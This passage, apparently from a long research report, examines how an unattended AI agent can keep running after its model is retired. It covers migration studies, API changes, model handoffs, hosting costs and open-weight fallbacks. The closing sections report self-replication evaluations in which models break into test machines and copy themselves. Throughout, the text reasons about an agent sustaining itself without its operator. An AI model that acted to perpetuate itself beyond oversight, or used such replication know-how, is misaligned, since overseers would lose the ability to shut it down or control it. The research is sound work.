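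Kim's two readers found silent failures of this kind in 14 of 180 genuine migrations (8%). Some handlers turned the error into an apologetic chat message, an empty result or made-up demonstration data. One app that identified dog breeds from photographs "always returned 'Golden Retriever'". Another project's AI analysis failed for weeks after the Gemini 2.0 Flash shutdown before anyone noticed.

The true rate must be higher than 8%, because silent failures that nobody has noticed leave no commit to find. Kim recommends that handlers around model calls fail loudly. For an unattended agent, a loud error helps only if it triggers a fallback. Suppose the example agent's harness turns a failed model call into an empty reply. Each morning the harness would fetch the news, get no instructions from the model, record the cycle as finished and stop until the next day. A model that checked its work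 more carefully could catch the silent failures in earlier sections, but not this one, because no model is running.

Changing the model's name does not always restore service, because a newer model may reject a request setting that the old one accepted. Anthropic's API, for example, returns an error if a request to Claude 4.7 or a later model changes the temperature, which controls how random the output is. About 7.5% of the commits mentioned changes to request settings.

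### How large the repairs were

Most of the edits were small. Kim sorted the applications by their code and measured the typical migration for each type.

| Type of application | Share | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agent or tool use | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Looks up documents for the model | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

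The 63-line figure for agents is less certain than the 6-line figure for simple applications. In the hand-checked sample, the three larger types had medians between 224 and 411 lines, although the sample contained few examples of them. A commit can also include unrelated work, which makes the migration look bigger than it was. Either way, an edit of this size is well within the range of upgrades that coding agents repair in benchmarks.

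In 94% of the migrations, the developer had to edit source code, which Kim takes to mean that the model's name was written into the program. That figure is probably too high for applications in general, because a developer who keeps the name in a server setting can change it without a commit, and a GitHub search would miss that migration. For an unattended agent, keeping the name in a separate setting is safer, because a simple script can change it without editing the harness.

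The projects rarely moved to another company. Of the 2,236 commits that named the new model, 8% switched provider and another 16% added a second provider beside the first. Most moved to a newer model from the provider that had retired the old one. Software that already routed its calls through a layer able to reach several models needed a median change of only 20 lines, but 70% of those migrations still came after shutdown. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, though the later ones came sooner after the shutdown.

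### What the study implies for an unattended agent

All these applications had maintainers. Kim could not count the projects that never migrated, including abandoned ones, which are the closest match to an agent whose operator has gone. Leaving them out makes the sample look healthier than public software as a whole. The sample also omits projects that moved early by changing a setting, which makes it look worse. Kim was the only author, and both people who read the sample came from the same group, so a replication by others would be valuable.

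The study mainly describes software that waits for a person to act. The difficulty of the work explains little of the delay, since most edits took a few lines and 43% of the matched commits credited an AI coding assistant as co-author. More likely, people had other things to do, had not seen the notice, or did not care much about the project. None of these reasons would limit a coding agent. An agent that read the provider's list of retirement dates every morning could make the change sooner than most of the developers in the study.

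Unlike the developers, an agent with only one model cannot migrate 39 days late. It has to finish before the shutdown, which only about 18% of the migrations in the study did. It also has to check for retirements without being asked. Agents rarely reread the documentation of a service they already know, so building a check into the harness would be more dependable than relying on the model to check.

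How often the harness has to check for shutdown notices depends on the model's notice period. A monthly check would give an agent on GPT-5 about six chances to see the notice before the shutdown, and an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about two. Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which a monthly check would probably have missed.

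## Can an agent switch to another hosted model?

An agent that sees a retirement notice in time can switch models only if its harness sends requests that the new model accepts, the new model can do the old one's job, and the provider gives the agent access to it. Both models answer requests until the shutdown date, so the agent can write and test the new call while still running on the old model, which avoids the circularity problem.

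### Changing the request

Suppose the operator wrote the example agent's harness for Claude Opus 4.5, and the agent has to move to Claude Opus 5. The main request might look like this:

```python
response = client.messages.create(
    model="claude-opus-4-5",
    max_tokens=2000,
    temperature=0,
    messages=history,
)
reply = response.content[0].text
```

Here `history` holds the conversation so far, and the last line takes the first block of the response as the answer. In its migration guide, Anthropic lists what breaks. If the agent changes only the model's name, the API returns an error, because Opus 5 accepts no temperature other than the default. If the agent then deletes that line, the request succeeds but the last line fails. Opus 5 reasons before answering unless the request turns this off, so the first block now belongs to the reasoning and the answer comes after it. A working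 version is:

```python
response = client.messages.create(
    model="claude-opus-5",
    max_tokens=16000,
    messages=history,
)
reply = "".join(b.text for b in response.content if b.type == "text")
```

The agent could easily overlook the higher output limit. Reasoning counts towards `max_tokens`, so with the old limit of 2,000 the answer could stop halfway without an error. Other habits of an older harness cause trouble too:

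| What the old harness does | Effect with Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Sets a fixed reasoning budget, such as 32,000 tokens | Error; an effort level replaces the budget |
| Writes the first characters of the model's reply, to force a format | Error |
| Edits or removes reasoning blocks before returning a tool's result | Error, but only once the model has used a tool |
| Estimates token use from the length of the text | Wrong estimate; the same text can take up to about 35% more tokens |

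A test with a single question would miss the third fault, so the agent should test a whole cycle that includes a tool call. Pinning can also hide the temperature fault until the server rejects the request, because an old copy of Anthropic's Python package still accepts the setting, which recent versions no longer define.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes similar edits. Programs must remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons, and GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through the Responses API, the newer of OpenAI's two main interfaces. Agents depend on tool calls, so a harness built on the older interface, Chat Completions, must move to the Responses API as well as change the model name. A developer reported an earlier form of this rule in the forum thread *Gpt-5.6 chat completion reasoning effort [bug / behavior change]*, where the error message gave two options, using the Responses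 API or turning reasoning off.

### Skills and gateways

Providers now publish tools that make these edits. A harness can read a model's shutdown date from OpenAI in machine-readable form, but the agent has to read the documentation to find the replacement. For example, OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in place of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Luna in place of GPT-4o. Changing the name isn't always enough, because the recommended replacement for GPT-5 pro is GPT-6.1 Sol with an extra setting. A script that changed only the name would get the model without its pro mode.

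In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users can type `$openai-docs` and ask the agent to migrate a project to the GPT-6 models. This loads a skill containing the changes in the migration guide. Other coding agents can download the same skill. Claude Code has had a similar skill since March 2026. According to Anthropic's *La competenza Claude API adesso è su CodeRabbit, JetBrains, Resolve AI* (2026), it updates model names, prompts and effort settings, and users can start it with `/claude-api migrate`. Microsoft offers a skill for moving programs to the Responses API. A coding agent using it scans the code, plans and makes the edits, and helps check the result.

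Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a success rate for its skill. Both skills probably work well on ordinary programs, because the edits are small, the documentation is exact, and a much more general skill raised GPT-5.5's score on DEPBENCH. But a person starts the migration in each case. An unattended agent would need a harness that runs the skill when a shutdown date appears. It would also need a current copy of the skill, because one saved two years earlier would describe the wrong models.

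A gateway avoids some of the editing. It is a program that sits between the harness and several providers, accepts every request in one format, translates it for the provider the harness has chosen, and translates the reply back. The agent can then change provider by changing a setting. Formats differ even between two of OpenAI's own APIs. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* explains that Chat Completions takes and returns a list of messages, while the Responses API works with separate items, so a message, a tool call and a tool's result are each a separate item.

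The gateway is also a dependency, and the formats around it change. Codex can run on other companies' models, and it used to reach them through either Chat Completions or a newer interface. Most outside services offered only Chat Completions, according to a code comment in the commit *Added deprecation notice for "chat" wire_api (#7897)*, but OpenAI removed that option from Codex in February 2026. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Custom Model Providers* (2026), Codex now needs a translating gateway such as LiteLLM to use services that offer only Chat Completions.

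This change was optional, since a pinned copy of Codex would have kept the old option. An agent that let Codex update itself could have lost its fallback to another company's model without noticing, because its main model kept working. Codex did give a warning beforehand, in a notice that would appear once per run, according to the original description of the change preserved in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex. The agent would see that notice only if its harness passed it to the model.

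### Old instructions, new model

Even after the code works, the new model may do the job differently, and one documented difference could stop an unattended agent. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question instead of making an assumption, and it may stop work to do so. Without an operator to answer, the agent would wait indefinitely. OpenAI supplies prompt wording that tells the model to carry on, and a harness could also answer every question automatically with an instruction to use its best judgement.

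GPT-6 Astra is also more sensitive to instructions in files that it reads, and conflicting guidance in one of them can make it pause. An agent that has written itself notes for years probably has some that conflict. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 checks its own work unprompted, and recommends deleting old instructions that tell it to double-check, because they now cause excessive checking. An agent that had added a step to read back every stored result, the remedy that worked best against outdated habits, might do the same check twice.

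Old prompts carry over fairly well. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a search product that turns questions into database queries, built in 2023 on GPT-4-32k. With the prompts unchanged, 98% of its tests passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and left out steps that were only implied, such as sorting by date when a question asked about a trend "over time". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that the program could not parse. The developers rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and examples, and all the tests then passed on GPT-4.1.

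Prompts tuned closely to one model are a harder case, and the evidence on them is mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that moving an optimised prompt to a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average on one test of reasoning about language, and left about 90% of individual answers unchanged. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), four models performed better with prompts optimised for other models. One such prompt, from a weaker model, raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.49% to 17.59%. Neither result suggests that an agent must rewrite its prompt to switch models.

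### Averages hide regressions

A newer model usually scores higher on average but can do worse on some of the tasks a particular agent performs. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 benchmark questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate was at least 20 percentage points lower and the drop was too large to be chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on instruction-following questions rose by 1.9 points, but GPT-5.5 was reliably worse on 8.3% of them and reliably better on 11.3%.

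Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same average fell by 3.9 points under strict grading, but by only 0.04 points when the grader ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers would hardly notice the change, but it might affect a harness, because the code that reads the model's replies is often as strict as the strict grader.

Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks with many questions that the models sometimes got wrong, so routine work should show fewer regressions. Still, an agent that does many kinds of task would probably get worse at one or more of them after switching models. If it does 20 kinds of task, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting worse, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$.

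An agent can't easily tell in advance which tasks the old model got right but the new one will get wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals such as the models' confidence in their answers, and none worked everywhere. The prompt also affects how many answers get worse. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 made 4.8% of previously correct judgements wrong with one prompt, and 11.5% with a prompt that forced the model through a rigid series of steps.

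In the same study, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, but going back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. An agent that keeps an older model as a fallback may therefore do worse if it reverts as soon as a problem appears.

An agent can check a replacement model before the shutdown by running saved examples of its own work through both models. One run of each isn't enough, because a model's answers vary. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open-weight models in which single runs missed 42% of the reliably changed items. Testing 50 saved cases ten times on each model takes 1,000 requests. With 2,000 tokens in and 500 out per request, that would cost $22.50 if both models charged Claude Opus 5's prices ($5 and $25 per million tokens), which an agent with a modest balance could afford once or twice a year.

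### Choosing a replacement without a person to judge

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful switch at Verint, which had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint says it faces such a migration roughly every 12 months. Internal checks on matters such as privacy, licences, cost and regional availability ruled out many models, leaving eleven candidates from five companies.

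The team first tested whether each model could reliably return its answer in the XML format that the product reads. OpenAI's two open-weight models failed, and the team eliminated them. Qwen3-32B also failed until the team added examples of correct output to its prompt. The team then compared correctness, the rate of "I don't know" answers, speed and style. It chose Qwen3-32B as the main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files.

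Casey and colleagues had tuned their prompt for Claude 3 Haiku, and they also tried to adapt it to Nova 2 Lite. They used the provider's advice, Amazon's automatic prompt optimiser, and a second optimiser that learns from examples. None of the new prompts was clearly better than the old one. The prompt from Amazon's optimiser scored about 3 points lower on a public set of questions. The prompt from the second optimiser made the model answer "I don't know" more often, which helped on the company's own questions but not on the public ones.

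An unattended agent could easily copy the format test, since ordinary code can decide whether a reply parses. Judging correctness is much harder. The team had three people grade a sample of answers to measure how far it could trust its automatic judge, which was also a language model. On the company's own questions, the best judge approved 37.5% of the answers that people had marked wrong, although the sample contained few wrong answers. An unattended agent would have no human grades to check its judge against. It would do better to check outcomes that code can verify, such as whether a message went to the right address, than to ask one model whether another's answer is good.

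### What the new model picks up from the old one's history

When a long-running agent switches models, the new model also receives the record of what the agent has done and why. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this on sequences of dependent tasks. In one, the agent buys six products that must fit together, one per session, within a shared budget. After about a quarter, half or three-quarters of a sequence, the researchers replaced the model and gave the new one everything the old one had written, including its reasoning.

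The new models took on the old ones' habits. For any measurable habit, such as how often the model's reasoning mentions the budget, let $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$ be the values when each model works alone, and $v_{\text{switch}}$ the value for the new model after it inherits the old one's history. The shift is

$$\pi = \frac{v_{\text{switch}} - v_{\text{new}}}{v_{\text{old}} - v_{\text{new}}}$$

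Suppose the old model mentions the budget in 10% of its steps and the new one in 60%. If the new model mentions it in only 15% after the switch, $\pi = (15-60)/(10-60) = 0.9$, so it has moved nine-tenths of the way to the old model's rate. Choi and colleagues found a shift of about this size when Qwen3.5-27B, which tracks the budget closely, inherited the history of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B.

A stronger model generally performed worse when it took over from a weaker one than when it did all the sessions itself. This was true even when the two histories matched in every success and failure, so the drop wasn't simply due to the weaker model buying the wrong products. Taking over from a stronger model usually helped a weaker one.

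Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, found a similar asymmetry when they switched models in the middle of a coding task. The next table shows results from both studies. Choi and colleagues measured the share of later sessions completed, averaged over three environments, and Ganz and colleagues measured the share of real bug reports solved.

| Switch | Full history | Summary | No history, edited files kept |
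|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker to stronger** | | | |
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 29.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6% | 43.8% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| **Stronger to weaker** | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 14.7% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2% | 16.9% | not tested |
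| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 65.6% | 66.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 81.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% |

When Choi and colleagues switched from a weaker model to a stronger one, summaries recovered only part of the loss, and the stronger model still did worse than when working alone. Starting fresh on the coding tasks, Opus 4.7 solved 79.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.7%. Sol came close to that score only when the researchers dropped Luna's history and kept the files Luna had edited.

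These losses are relative to using the stronger model from the start, which is no longer possible for an agent whose model is retired after years of work. Switching still gave better results than keeping the weaker model. Haiku 4.5 alone solved 60.7% of the coding tasks, and Opus 4.7 solved 69.2% even with Haiku's full history.

A retirement usually moves an agent to a newer and stronger model, so the agent should change models between tasks and hand over a summary and its files instead of the full record. If it has to fall back on a cheaper model, Choi and colleagues' results support keeping the full record, and Ganz and colleagues' results are at least evidence against dropping it. It matters little whether the old or the new model writes the summary. Their summaries worked equally well for the GPT pair, and the old model's was about two points better for the Claude pair, so an agent that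 lost its old model before writing a summary could have the new one write it.

Choi and colleagues used only open-weight models, since the raw reasoning of the main closed ones isn't available, and ran each condition once. Their sequences had at most 16 sessions. Nobody has tested a history of hundreds of sessions, where the old habits might be stronger or might have less effect among so much other material.

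### Permission to use the model

In all these experiments, the researchers had already arranged access to both models. An agent running without its operator has whatever access the operator set up beforehand.

An agent that switches to another model from the same provider can usually keep using its existing key and balance. Most of the projects in Kim's study switched this way. But providers restrict some models and uses to approved customers. OpenAI will retire a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-cyber-preview, on 1 February 2027 and recommends replacing it with "the most capable cyber model available to you". The replacement depends on the customer, so a script cannot look it up in a list. OpenAI also limits each customer's monthly usage according to their usage tier.

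An agent with access to a model may still have some requests refused. Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's models may refuse requests on high-risk cybersecurity topics, and people who do legitimate security work can apply to a verification programme for looser limits. An agent that scans its own server for vulnerabilities might be refused. A refusal arrives as a normal response with a field that identifies it as a refusal, so a harness that doesn't check the field could treat the task as finished. Anthropic has a beta option that automatically sends refused requests to another of its models.

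Moving to a different provider requires an account, a way to pay and acceptance of the provider's terms. An operator can arrange these in an afternoon. An abandoned agent may have no payment card, and nobody to accept the terms on whose behalf it acts. None of the studies above tested whether an agent could meet these requirements by itself, and skill at editing code says little about it. The agent's options therefore depend mostly on the keys it already holds:

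| What the agent holds | Where it can go when its model retires | What ends its access |
|---|---|---|
| One provider's key | That provider's other models | A cancelled or expired key, a closed account or an empty balance |
| One key to a platform that sells several companies' models | Any model on the platform that the account may use | The same events, now at the platform |
| Keys from several providers, with money in each account | Any of those providers' models, after changes to the request format | The loss of every account |

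An agent with one provider's key can switch models each time that provider retires one, but it loses access if it loses the key. A separate account with a second provider protects against that. If each account has a 20% chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is 4%. Real accounts are rarely that independent, because the same card may pay for both and both providers may send their warnings to the same unread inbox.

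The second account has to exist before the operator leaves. A small balance covers occasional test requests, but it pays for very little work after the first account fails unless income or an automatic payment refills it.

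## Can an agent run on open-weight models instead?

An agent that switches from one hosted model to another still depends on a company that can close its account or retire the model. An open-weight model can remove that dependence, because its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and the agent can run them on a machine it controls. Good models need expensive hardware, though, so an agent with a small budget would probably pay a hosting company to run the model, and that company can stop serving it.

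### Downloaded weights and hosted weights

To run a downloaded model, the agent needs an inference server, an ordinary program that loads the weights and answers requests. No outside company can switch off the model or the server. If the agent pins the server's version, as it does with its Python packages, the model will behave the same next year as it does today. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, lists this permanence among the benefits of open weights in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI also lists it as a risk, because a developer who releases a dangerous model cannot recall the copies.

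The agent can still lose its copy of the weights if its disk fails, and would then have to download them again from a public site that may no longer offer them. A frozen model's training also doesn't cover later events, so after two years the agent would have to learn about new package versions from their documentation, which agents often don't read unless told to.

Hosting companies retire open-weight models too. In its *Model Support Policy*, the cloud company DigitalOcean promises to email customers 14 days before it withdraws a model. After the withdrawal, requests return a "not found" error. On 3 April 2026 DigitalOcean withdrew two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, and recommended replacing the Llama model with one almost nine times as large. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice. An agent that checked for notices once a month could easily miss a 14-day notice period.

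But anyone who had downloaded Llama 3.1 8B could keep using it, and researchers at Anthropic were installing it on test devices six months later. Other companies may also keep serving an open-weight model after one host drops it, which customers can't count on with a closed model. The agent would need an account with one of those companies before it lost access through the first host.

The same weights can perform differently at different hosts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code through several hosts. The agent missed 61% of the items it should have found when Baidu served the model and 42% when Novita did. Each figure comes from about 50 runs, so part of the difference may be chance. Hosts can compress a model or limit how much text it reads at once, and either could affect the results. An agent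 that changes hosts should therefore rerun its saved test cases, even though the model's name is the same.

### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a machine has to hold its parameters in memory. The memory in bytes is

$$M = \frac{P \times b}{8}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $b$ the number of bits that store each one. Developers often release models at 16 bits per parameter. Compressing them to 4 bits, which is called quantisation, cuts the memory to a quarter and usually costs some accuracy.

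| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB |
| A model of one trillion parameters | 1,000 billion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

Real files are close to these sizes. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) used a 4-bit copy of Gemma 3 1B that took up 768 MB, about 50% more than the formula gives, probably because such files keep some parameters at higher precision. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the size of GLM-5.2 as over 1 TB, which is consistent with the 16-bit figure.

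The machine also needs memory for the conversation history, which can take up more space than the model. For each token, the model stores a set of numbers in every layer so that it does not have to reprocess the text. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each, or about 131 kB per token at two bytes per number. A history of 100,000 tokens takes 13 GB, while the model takes only 4 GB at 4 bits per weight. An agent on a small machine therefore has to keep its history short.

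Speed depends mostly on how fast the machine can read its memory. To write one token, the model has to read every parameter it uses for that token, so

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory read per second}}{\text{size of the parameters used per token}}$$

An ordinary server without a graphics processor might read 50 GB per second from memory. Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits would then write at most $50/13.5 \approx 3.7$ tokens per second, and a 500-token reply would take more than two minutes. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. One with 35 billion parameters that uses 3 billion at a time could write up to 33 tokens per second on the same server, but would still need 17.5 GB of memory to hold them all. Real speeds are lower, and the model also needs time to read its input.

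The slow speeds might be acceptable for an agent that sends one news summary each morning, but they would be a serious problem for repairing code, which can take dozens of model calls and long stretches of reasoning.

### What it costs each month

Rental prices for graphics processors vary by company and change often, so the prices here are round assumptions: $0.50 an hour for a card with 24 GB of memory and $2.50 an hour for one with 80 GB. A month has about 730 hours.

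One 24 GB card costs $365 a month and can hold Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits per parameter, with about 10 GB left for the conversation. A one-trillion-parameter model needs 500 GB at the same precision, which fits on eight 80 GB cards that together cost $20 an hour, or $14,600 a month.

The example agent could not afford either. Making 33 requests a day to Claude Opus 5, each as long as the test requests priced earlier, would cost about $22.50 a month. The small card would cost 16 times as much and run a weaker model.

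Renting the large machine for one hour a day would cut its cost to about $600 a month. But the machine would have to download 500 GB of weights each time, which takes 67 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. The agent could pay to store the weights next to the rented machine, if the rental company offers that.

Hosted open-weight models are much cheaper because many customers share the hardware. AISI estimated that one long test run of 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

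For an agent with a fixed balance, such prices could matter more than protection from model retirement. If model calls are its main expense, a model that costs a tenth as much makes the balance last nearly ten times as long. The agent could also keep a small model on its own server as a last resort, since the files take only a few gigabytes of disk space and cost nothing when the model isn't running.

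### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. That is about the gap between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2).

AISI measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity tasks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer tests, in which the agent had to work through a simulated company network of about 20 machines, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on the long tests it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and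 not among the leaders. AISI treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

An earlier comparison, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, also found a wider gap on long tasks. It put the gap at four months on an index of mainstream benchmarks and at up to eight months on METR's measure of how long a task models can complete. The report suggested that developers of open models may tune them more heavily for popular benchmarks, or that the models may struggle more with long tasks. Either would be a problem for an unattended agent running on an open model, because its work is long and isn't covered by benchmarks.

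The gap is not shrinking steadily. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, and later one of four to seven months. But the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, trailed by six to seven months.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability, because closed models have improved quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. In a joint UK and US test reported by The Decoder, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

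AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. Breaking into networks and repairing one's own email code both involve running commands and reading errors, but repairing the code is much easier.

The lag matters less for replacing a retired model, because open-weight models have usually caught up with a model by the time its provider retires it. Recent general-purpose models stay available for 14 to 16 months, which is longer than any of these gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic will soon retire, scores 147.2 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so Kimi K2.6 may not be better, but an agent that moved to it would probably not lose much general ability. The agent would be behind the newest closed models, but it does not need those to keep doing its old job.

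### What a small model gives up

Kimi K2.6 is far too large for one graphics card, and the comparison is less favourable for models that fit. Epoch AI scores a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, released in February 2026, at 144.9. That is about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship of August 2025, and 2.3 points below Sonnet 4.5. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models released up to a year earlier, and the Qwen model fits that pattern.

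Small models seem to lose more reliability than the index suggests. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that models of up to 30 billion parameters could already complete many separate steps of a long technical job, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. An unattended agent has a similar task whenever it must notice a fault, find the cause, edit the code and test it.

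A somewhat bigger model may not handle tool faults much better, since Zhu, Ma and colleagues found that recovery from these faults improved far less with model size than ordinary task success did.

Very small models make errors that a large one would rarely make. Saxton ran Gemma 3 1B on a cheap computer with 4 GB of memory that controls some of the devices in a house. Given three rules and a list of three devices, the model followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then switched on a garage light that was not on the list. This was one model in one evening's experiment, but a harness has to guard against such errors. A line of code could have rejected any device not on the list. The validator that Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy tested works on the same principle.

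A small model could therefore run the example agent's daily cycle if ordinary code checked its output, but it would be a poor choice for repairing the harness.

### Can open models do the maintenance?

Luo and colleagues tested no open-weight models on DEPBENCH. GPT-5.5, which scored highest, came out in April 2026. If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months on this kind of work, a rough guess is that they will reach about the same score between August and December 2026. This assumes the lag is similar on DEPBENCH and on the benchmarks used to measure it, which nobody has checked.

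On the easier repairs in TimeMachine-bench, the best open-weight model succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 99% for Claude Sonnet 4. For an agent that breaks once or twice a year with a clear error, this difference is small in the first year. Over ten such repairs, the chance of getting all of them right is 35% with a 90% success rate and 90% with a 99% success rate ($0.90^{10}$ and $0.99^{10}$).

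Two of the studies of longer maintenance included open-weight models. In SWE-CI, the only two models that avoided regressions in more than half of the tasks were closed. In SWE-Maintain, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the closed GPT-5.6-Luna both did worse on their own earlier code, so switching to open weights neither causes nor solves that problem.

Companies use open models for real work. Verint, for example, chose Qwen3-32B as the main model for a service that answers questions from documents, which is easier than maintaining code. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, but this is their opinion.

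### Tests of self-deployment

To keep running on open weights, an agent might have to set up the model itself. Safety researchers have tested this skill because it is part of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines without human help. Their evaluations also cover abilities that switching models doesn't require, such as breaking into computers, so an overall score is only weak evidence of whether an agent could install its own replacement.

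RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, has 20 evaluations covering four areas: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations, and two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves and keep access.

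AISI said that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A real attempt would require several actions in sequence without being detected, and the tasks were simpler than their real counterparts. AISI had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

Larger open-weight models were much better at starting copies of themselves in 2025. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 never started a copy. The largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, did so in 80% of runs, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did so in every run.

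By May 2026, an open-weight model that runs on a single high-end graphics processor could break into test computers and start working copies of itself there. In tests by Palisade Research, a US research organisation, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B did this in 33% of attempts (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). An older, larger Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 19%. Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights are not public, installed a Qwen model instead of itself and succeeded in 81% of attempts.

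The researchers had planted security flaws in the target computers, and real networks often have monitoring and other defences. The outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the result as a sign of how hacking tools are developing, and did not think it showed AI systems escaping control.

Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic reported the newest tests in October 2026. In one, an agent running on Qwen3.5-9B had to get a model running on nine types of hardware, from a small hobbyist board to datacentre chips, and succeeded on eight. This result is the most relevant to a fallback, and it suggests that even a small model can do the installation, at least when it already has access to the machine.

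In another test, the agent had to spread across eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

| Evaluation | Result | What was artificial |
|---|---|---|
| RepliBench (AISI) | Over 60% on 11 evaluations for two models from summer 2025 | Simplified tasks in a controlled setting |
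| Palisade's test (Min) | 33% for Qwen3.6-27B copying itself | Target computers with planted security flaws |
| Installing a model on varied hardware (Zhou and Freeman) | 8 of 9 hardware types for Qwen3.5-9B | The agent did not have to gain access to the machines |
| Spreading across devices (Zhou and Freeman) | All eight devices in four of five trials for GLM-5.2 | Emulated devices without a normal access check; GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B |

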